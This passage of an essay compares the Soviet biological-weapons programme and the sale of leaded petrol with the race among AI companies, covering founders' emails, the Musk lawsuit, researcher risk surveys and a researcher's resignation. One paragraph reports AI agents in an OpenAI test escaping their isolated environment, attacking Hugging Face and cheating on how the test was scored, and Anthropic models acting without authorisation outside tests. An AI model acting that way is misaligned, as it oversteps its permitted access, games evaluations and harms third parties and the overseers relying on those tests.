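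Soviet officials also found support for their suspicions in open sources. In 1970 an American army journal published a speculative article about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would usually have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers tended to read American publications the same way. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing no weapons work there would not have reassured anyone who believed it had moved elsewhere.

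That belief survived although Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. KGB officers told scientists at compulsory briefings that the United States was making biological weapons, but according to the University of Maryland slides they never produced any evidence. The claim helped Ovchinnikov get his laboratories and Smirnov keep his programme, and few of the people who could check it had anything to gain by disproving it. In such conditions a false belief about a rival can last for years on very little evidence, and a report from a double agent may do almost nothing to strengthen it.

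The men at the top may not have believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. Leitenberg lists unilateral advantage among the possible motives, and cites the view of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, that signing the treaty was a cynical deception. Like a firm in a prisoner's dilemma, a general who valued these weapons would have wanted them whether or not the Americans were cheating, either to keep up or to get ahead.

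If Soviet leaders reasoned like this, the story of American cheating served mainly to persuade the scientists and the sceptical officers. Accurate information about the United States would have done little to change the leaders' decisions. Inspections might have done more, by making it harder to keep such weapons secretly, but a government that intended to cheat would probably not have let inspectors in.

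### Who could have objected

Guillemin points out that none of the major biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century could have existed without the active help of biologists and doctors. A programme that broke a treaty therefore had to keep many educated people from objecting. The Soviet authorities did this partly by giving different people different accounts of the work. In the civilian institutes, one account was that the research was ordinary civilian work, and about 15% of it was. Staff with more access were told they were working on defence against biological attack. Only a few people had official clearance to know about the weapons. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 employees had it.

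Despite the secrecy, Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in Biopreparat, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But guessing its purpose was not enough to show that it was illegal. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles that set out what it banned. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists in the military institutes knew of it, and their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it.

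The programme was also secret from much of the government. The Politburo left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence, and there was no independent legislature to question them. In 1990 only four men officially knew everything about the programme. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was not among them, though he knew the government was hiding something. That year Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought the foreign ministry a written denial for its diplomats to use. The deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him "none of what is written here is true", but the ministry had no power over the programme.

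The American deception also depended on secrecy. It continued while other officials were trying to negotiate a ban, and it ended soon after one outsider learned of it and told someone with the authority to intervene. In 1949, critics of the hydrogen bomb could at least make their case in a secret report to the president. No comparable objection to the Soviet expansion has come to light, but the archives are closed, so there may have been one.

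### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Workers at a military compound there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody had replaced it. Anthrax escaped into the air and reached a nearby ceramics factory. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The number of deaths is uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figure of 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses put the toll at about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases over 43 days.

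The best evidence against the official story of bad meat was where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and bad meat would not explain why the victims were concentrated downwind of a laboratory.

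The Soviet leadership continued the programme after the accident, even though it had killed dozens of the citizens the programme was supposed to protect. The present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has described joint party and government decrees that supported the work in 1973, 1981 and 1985, the last two after the accident. The Carter and Reagan administrations asked for an explanation six or seven times in total. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that such questions were harming the convention.

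### How the programme came to light

Western intelligence knew little about the programme until Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. In May 1990 the American and British governments protested privately to Moscow. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memorandum about biological weapons, which the National Security Archive has published. Zaikov admitted to the programme but, according to Leitenberg, included some disinformation and claimed that the United States had a programme too. Soviet officials were still using that claim to defend their work to Gorbachev nineteen years after the American deception ended.

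In 1986 the Politburo began discussing how to destroy the weapons stocks, but the armed forces obtained repeated delays, and research continued. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed but denied it. He was losing control of the country and needed the military's support, and the Western governments did not want to weaken him further by making the dispute public.

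Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then disputed the terms for several years, and the talks ended in 1996 without that access. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and under Vladimir Putin the government again denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme. Countries had meanwhile begun negotiating a protocol to verify compliance with the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

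## How leaded petrol was sold despite warnings

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, after scientists had warned them that it might poison the public. Unlike those behind the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet germ-weapons programme, they had no hostile power, real or claimed, to justify the risk. By the early 1970s American cars were burning at least 200,000 tons of lead a year.

### What the lead was for

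If the fuel and air in a petrol engine ignite too early, the engine makes a knocking noise, loses efficiency and suffers damage, as Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. This knocking limited how far engineers could compress the mixture, and so how much power they could get from a gallon of fuel. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a liquid called tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Two to four grams treated a gallon and cost about a cent.

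Leaded petrol allowed higher compression, which made cars faster and saved fuel at a time when government geologists expected American oil to run out. It also suited General Motors, which trailed Ford and hoped to overtake it with bigger, more powerful cars. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and bring in about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive without the word "lead" on the label. The chemical company DuPont, a part-owner of General Motors, helped to make the additive.

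The partners told the public that only lead would stop engine knock. Kovarik uses their own papers to show that they knew otherwise. Ethanol, an alcohol made from crops, stopped knock just as well when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel, and about two dozen other countries used it. Benzene also worked. General Motors had studied ethanol since 1916, and Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 memo. According to a 1936 DuPont history, one early purpose of the lead was to bring in high-compression engines that could switch to alcohol when the oil ran out.

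Ethyl owned the patents on putting lead in petrol, while anyone could mix in alcohol. A blend that was one-fifth alcohol would also have contained one-fifth less petrol for oil companies to sell. It is harder to judge whether alcohol could have competed with lead on cost. Ford told a government adviser in 1925 that distillers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, a gallon of 10% blend would have needed one or two cents' worth of alcohol, which would have replaced some petrol, so it might have competed with a cent's worth of lead. But Ford was a rival of General Motors and was passing on a report, and it is uncertain whether distillers could have supplied the whole country at that price.

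### Warnings before the first sale

Doctors already knew that lead poisoned printers, painters and smelter workers. Alice Hamilton, a physician who later taught at Harvard, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois industry. Nobody had studied what would happen if millions of cars spread small amounts of lead through the streets.

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) describes what officials did next. One proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, which made the public the test subjects. Hugh Cumming, the surgeon general and head of the service, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered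 the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously. They had no experimental data, he said, but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 the company obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials left the word "lead" out of their letters in case the press saw them.

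### The deaths of 1924

Pure tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous than the petrol that contains a trace of it. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat production "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. Workers had to open the reactors between batches and breathed the vapour.

In late October 1924, at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, five of 49 workers died within days and 35 others became ill, many with tremors and hallucinations. Kovarik counts seven deaths there. Estimates of deaths across all the companies' plants range from 13 to at least 19. Company officials blamed the workers for carelessness. Midgley washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters and said he could do so every day without risk, although about a year earlier he had gone to Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

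New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in the streets. Hamilton and other scientists pointed out that the bureau's investigators had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect the way it would in a city.

### The conference of May 1925

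Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on the 20th Cumming convened more than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said civilisation depended on better motor fuels. Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior at General Motors, argued that other ways of stopping knock could not supply the bulk of ordinary petrol. Four months later Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl's product or better.

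Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in April that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. Hamilton argued that a company might control lead inside a factory but nobody could control it across a whole country.

Most of the public health experts disagreed with the warnings, with some reason, since nobody had shown that exhaust from leaded petrol had made anyone ill. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that figures from large cities gave health officials no grounds for a ban. A doctor who had treated 39 of the Bayway workers found that some were excreting lead but had no symptoms. This could mean that the body tolerated small amounts of lead or that many cases of poisoning were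 going unnoticed. The doctor feared the second and wanted the fuel withheld.

Some apparently independent experts had ties to the industry. Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio health department, argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning. The public did not know that he was also a consultant to Ethyl. In a private letter he agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body, but he feared that progress would stop if governments restricted everything of that kind.

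Cumming told the conference that his service had no power under federal law to stop the sale of leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful. The delegates asked him to appoint seven experts, who would use public money and report by the following January if they could.

### A study of 252 men

The committee had about seven months. Its investigators examined five groups of men in Ohio.

| Group | Men |
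|---|---|
| Drivers using petrol without lead | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling petrol without lead | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

A committee investigating leaded petrol found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among the men who worked with it. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban if suitable rules governed distribution and use. Its estimate of lead in street air relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In the 1960s, independent scientists measured far more lead in city air than the committee had estimated.

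The study could have revealed severe poisoning in adults within about two years, but not slow damage over decades, and it included no children. The committee members knew of these limits. They warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the surgeon general to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The Public Health Service did not continue it, and the press widely reported that leaded petrol was safe. Sales resumed in June 1926.

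### Kehoe's rule

In 1924 General Motors hired Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate its factory poisonings. He told the 1925 conference that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol at once. Until then, he argued, it was too useful to discard "on the basis of opinion". The historian Alan Loeb later called this position the Kehoe rule.

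Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, follows Loeb in pointing out that the rule benefited Ethyl whether or not lead in petrol was harmful. Ethyl was right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, Ethyl would profit during the many years it took to prove this, while the public suffered the harm. The promise to stop was also voluntary, and Ethyl would decide whether anyone had met the condition.

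A government that followed Henderson's opposite rule would forbid almost everything, because nobody can prove that a substance has no ill effects at all, as a defender of leaded petrol pointed out in 1975. The 1926 committee had suggested a compromise of allowing sales while publicly funded scientists kept looking for harm, but Kehoe persuaded the Public Health Service to leave that work to the industry.

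For about forty years the industry paid for nearly all American research on lead, and most of the money went to Kehoe. The industry built his laboratory and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He became Ethyl's medical director and boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

This arrangement could delay action even if Kehoe falsified nothing. He defined harm as poisoning that a doctor could recognise, and concluded that it did not occur below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in adults, or 60 in children. Because his definition excluded subtler damage, his studies were unlikely to find it.

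Kehoe also had trouble finding people who had not been exposed. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) recounts that he first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. When critics objected, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in their blood too, but they ate from pottery that contained lead. Continued sales meant that cars spread lead everywhere, which made unexposed people even harder to find and the proof that the rule required harder to obtain.

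Other scientists had little encouragement to look for harm from lead. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered to fund his research. When he refused, they threatened to sue him, and the work stopped.

### Patterson and Needleman

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was using lead in meteorites to estimate the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air, the water and his own hair was contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory, and measurements there convinced him that other scientists' instruments and chemicals had been contaminated too. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people had before industry. City air held more than one microgram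 of lead per cubic metre, more than 2,000 times the natural level, which he put at 0.0005 micrograms.

Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could see how wrong it was. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson told the same senators that health agencies should not work with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous. According to Needleman, Patterson had by then turned down research money from Ethyl. He later lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his institute's trustees tried to have him dismissed.

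Patterson had removed the main reason for thinking typical levels of lead were safe by showing that they were not natural, but he had not shown that they harmed anyone. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, looked for evidence of harm. He and his colleagues collected teeth, which record past exposure better than blood does, from about 2,500 primary-school children and compared the lead in them with the children's performance at school. After they had allowed for family income and other differences, children with more lead did worse on every measure.

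*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says the first convincing evidence that fairly low lead exposure reduces IQ appeared in 1979, the year of Needleman's study. Studies like his cannot rule out every other explanation, but researchers in other countries obtained similar results. Needleman faced two accusations of misconduct, and official reviewers cleared him both times. The second accusation, in 1991, began with a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl.

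### What the lead cost

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points each. The average loss for people born between 1966 and 1970 was 5.9 points.

1. They took blood measurements from national surveys of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016.
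2. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so they predicted blood lead from 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans had used.
3. They sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead and gave each band an IQ loss, based on a pooled analysis of studies in several countries.
4. They multiplied each loss by the number of people in the band and added up the results.

The total is given to nine digits but is much less certain than that, and the main paper gives no margin of error. By the researchers' figures, people born from 1961 to 1975 account for about 42% of the loss, and blood lead was predicted for all of them. The total also includes lead from every source. Petrol was the largest, but children would have taken in some lead from paint and pipes anyway.

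Scientists have also disputed the pooled analysis behind the third step. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that it used the blood test taken closest to the IQ test. That measure had the strongest link with IQ, perhaps because of other influences that the studies had not controlled well. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, at first including Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure had the strongest link. The prior agreement answers the charge that they chose the measure after seeing which result they liked, but such a rule could still make the estimate too high. McFarland and colleagues think their own figure is more likely to be too low, because a single blood test misses lead built up over years.

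In addition to the loss of IQ, lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out, according to an estimate in a 1985 government study cited by Type Investigations (2000).

### Who gained and who paid

Few of the people who chose leaded petrol were acting against their own interests. The companies' owners collected the profits, while most of the harm fell on children, who had no say. Executives and their families breathed the same air, but the harm to them was tiny compared with what they earned. Midgley, who poisoned himself, came closest to being a victim of his own product. The father of a man who died at Bayway said company doctors had told his son the work would not hurt him.

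Motorists also chose the fuel, but its name and label hid the lead in it. A driver who knew about the lead and gave up the fuel would have had a worse-running car or had to find another blend, while the air in the street would have stayed almost the same. Drivers therefore also faced a collective-action problem, which one company's honesty would not have solved.

Competition explains some of the haste in 1923, and perhaps some of the deaths in the factories, but not the decades of sales that followed. Ethyl held the patents, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. No rival was about to overtake the company with something more dangerous. Ethyl would have lost its main business if it had stopped, which was reason enough to continue. Such commercial pressure, which AI companies also face, can keep a harmful product on sale even without a race between competitors.

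### How it ended

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90%, and lead was not one of them. General Motors thought the best way to comply was the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so the company needed unleaded petrol. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer earned anything from the additive.

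The Environmental Protection Agency also wanted to remove lead for health reasons. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was in 1972 to find scientists who would support this in public. The agency's lawyers did not need to satisfy Kehoe's rule, because the agency read the act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. In 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976 and held that the government did not have to prove actual harm first. Needleman's study appeared three years later, so it strengthened the case for removing lead but did not start the process.

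Catalytic converters created a market for unleaded petrol from 1975, but owners of older cars kept buying leaded petrol, which still made up 40% of sales in 1985. Regulators cut the lead limit to 0.1 grams per gallon from January 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. The average blood lead level in young children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978, a quarter of Kehoe's threshold for children, to 3.6 in the 1990s.

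In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings from phasing out leaded petrol worldwide would be more than ten times the cost. Sales for cars did not end worldwide until 2021, and some propeller aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

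## Why people who feared AI founded AI companies

Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI warned that the technology they were building might destroy humanity, whereas the makers of leaded petrol insisted that their product was safe. Several of these founders gave the danger of AI as a reason to build it themselves, because they feared that someone less careful would build it first.

### From DeepMind to xAI

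Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance of human extinction soon after AI reached human level at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, invested in DeepMind and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the field. Google bought the company in 2014 after promising its founders an ethics board.

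In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email he sent Elon Musk on 25 May, in which he said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his subsequent proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" staffed by many of the field's top 50 or so people. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation".

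Altman was also planning a public letter about regulating AI. In June he suggested holding it until the laboratory was under way, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, and Musk agreed. DeepMind responded to the new competitor at once. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman warning that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill it.

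OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit with an announced commitment of $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, and its leaders realised that AGI would cost far more than they had imagined. In 2017 they discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. In an email to Musk, listed by Tech Emails, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said he shared Musk's concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and gave it as a reason not to let Musk have such power either. Musk left the board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

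Dario Amodei led OpenAI's research while it built GPT-3, then the most capable language model. He and several colleagues left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025, when the two companies were fierce competitors, Amodei looked back on the departure and told the newsletter *Big Technology* that anyone who works for a leader with insincere motives is contributing to something bad. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gave a less personal reason, that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe.

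Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When Musk announced the company in July, Hagy (2023) noted that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were now racing each other to build a superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

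OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI, and Musk distrusted both. None of the new companies replaced the companies their founders distrusted. In 2010 DeepMind was almost alone in openly trying to build AGI, and by 2023 it had at least three well-funded rivals.

### The lawsuit

Many of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He said they had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. At a three-week trial in May 2026, he said OpenAI had betrayed its mission, while its executives said it had to change to survive in a very expensive industry. Its lawyers added that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports.

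The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk had asked for $150 billion and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he would appeal. OpenAI points to a November 2015 email that complicates Musk's story, in which he suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

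The emails are better evidence of motive than a press release because the people who wrote them did not expect the public to read them. But in May 2015 Altman wanted the support of Elon Musk, who was very rich and already feared Google, so Altman had reason to present his plan as a defence against Google even if he had other motives.

### Testing the replaceability argument

Altman's email makes a short version of the replaceability argument. The full version has three premises.

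1. Other people will build the technology whatever this group does.
2. A careful builder is better than a careless one.
3. One more builder does not speed up the race much.

Altman had good grounds in 2015 for the first premise, that somebody will build AI anyway, because Google already owned DeepMind and was spending heavily. But he reached that conclusion before anyone had tried to negotiate limits, and he then put off the letter on regulation. Acting on the premise also helps to make it true, because each founder who does so creates another company that the next founder can cite as proof.

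The premise that someone else would do the work anyway is stronger for an employee than for a founder. A company can usually hire another engineer, but few people could have raised the money for OpenAI or persuaded its first researchers to join. Even if somebody was bound to build AGI eventually, the date could matter a great deal, as York argued about the hydrogen bomb.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

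The second premise is nearly a truism, but it supports founding a company only if a careful company replaces a careless one. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 10% chance.

| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The careless company builds alone | 20% |
| The careful company joins, each is equally likely to win, and only the winner's AI is dangerous | 15% |
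| The same, but the extra competition makes each company's AI a third more dangerous | 20% |
| Both companies finish, and either AI could independently cause the disaster | 28% |

In the second row, the newcomer lowers the risk by a quarter. In the third, haste cancels the benefit, and in the last, humanity would have been safer without the newcomer. Real AI companies have so far been closest to the last row, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) all build advanced models. A careful company could still make up for this if its rivals adopted its safety techniques, or if it persuaded governments to regulate them all.

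Good intentions may not make a company careful enough. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test would be scored and how to cheat on it. Anthropic's models have also taken unauthorised actions outside their tests.

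OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 appears to have sped up the race among AI companies. Google's managers declared a "code red", according to *The New York Times*, and in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Faster chips and Google's own research would have led to similar products eventually, so nobody can say how many months or years earlier they arrived because of ChatGPT.

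Anthropic took this danger seriously at first and tried not to push the frontier. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that it had trained its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and withheld it from the public until other companies' models had narrowed the gap. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) estimated that Anthropic was one of the three most capable AI companies by September 2026.

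### The race to the top

Amodei also defends Anthropic by appealing to a "race to the top", the hope that one firm's good safety practices will push its rivals to match them. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the aim was to set things up so that every company could behave well, rather than to be the one good company. He counts it as a success when competitors copy Anthropic, even though Anthropic then loses an advantage.

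1. A company adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see.
2. Customers, recruits or governments reward it.
3. Rivals copy the practice to keep up.
4. The copying removes more danger than the company adds by competing.

There is some evidence that other AI companies follow Anthropic's example on safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it would test for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also points to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Anthropic supported early and other companies later took up. But the British government was asking AI companies for safety policies during the same months, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Writing a policy also costs much less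 than delaying a product. It would be stronger evidence if competitors copied something like Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause under certain conditions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Anthropic's race to the top depends on its also taking part in the race to build better models. Rivals watch Anthropic's safety practices because its models are among the best. To keep their attention, it has to keep training and selling better models, which pushes those rivals to do the same. Whether the race to the top does more good than harm depends on the fourth step, for which there is hardly any evidence, because no one has found a way to compare the benefit of a copied safety test with the harm of a few months of faster progress.

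### What AI researchers expect

Fear of AI is also common among researchers who did not found AI companies. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%.

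AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10%, and the average was 18% because some people gave much higher figures. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Yet they disagreed about whether AI should slow down. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

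These figures need some caution. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks employees of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the 2023 questions inflated the estimates. Wording does affect some answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, though someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more often about fake videos.

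Smaller studies cover the automation of AI research, which could let AI improve faster than people can follow. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed ranked this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*).

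### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed that no rival would be as responsible.

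Coxon worried about extinction from models a year or so away, especially AI that could improve itself without people, but he did not think existing models could cause it. He did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith, and Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports that he believed Amodei was sincere. But if building AI safely took ten years and competition left only two, Coxon said, a company would cut corners. He decided against staying at Anthropic to change it from within because he thought people who did so ended up keeping the race going.

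Two of Anthropic's research leaders largely agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and a few days later he called for the industry to slow down.

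Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics suspected a campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon said he made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and AI safety advocates, who helped spread his message.

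Coxon's resignation cost him money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. His sincerity doesn't make his forecast right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. His testimony is strongest on what his colleagues believed, which Hubinger and Marks confirmed.

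### How staff live with the risk

Many staff acknowledge the danger, so ignorance cannot explain why they stay. Psychologists have studied several other influences, though mostly in people who do not work on AI.

Motivated reasoning is people's tendency to find arguments more convincing when the conclusions suit them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues showed it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a road accident and had them negotiate damages, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. Knowing their roles beforehand changed how the volunteers read the evidence. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

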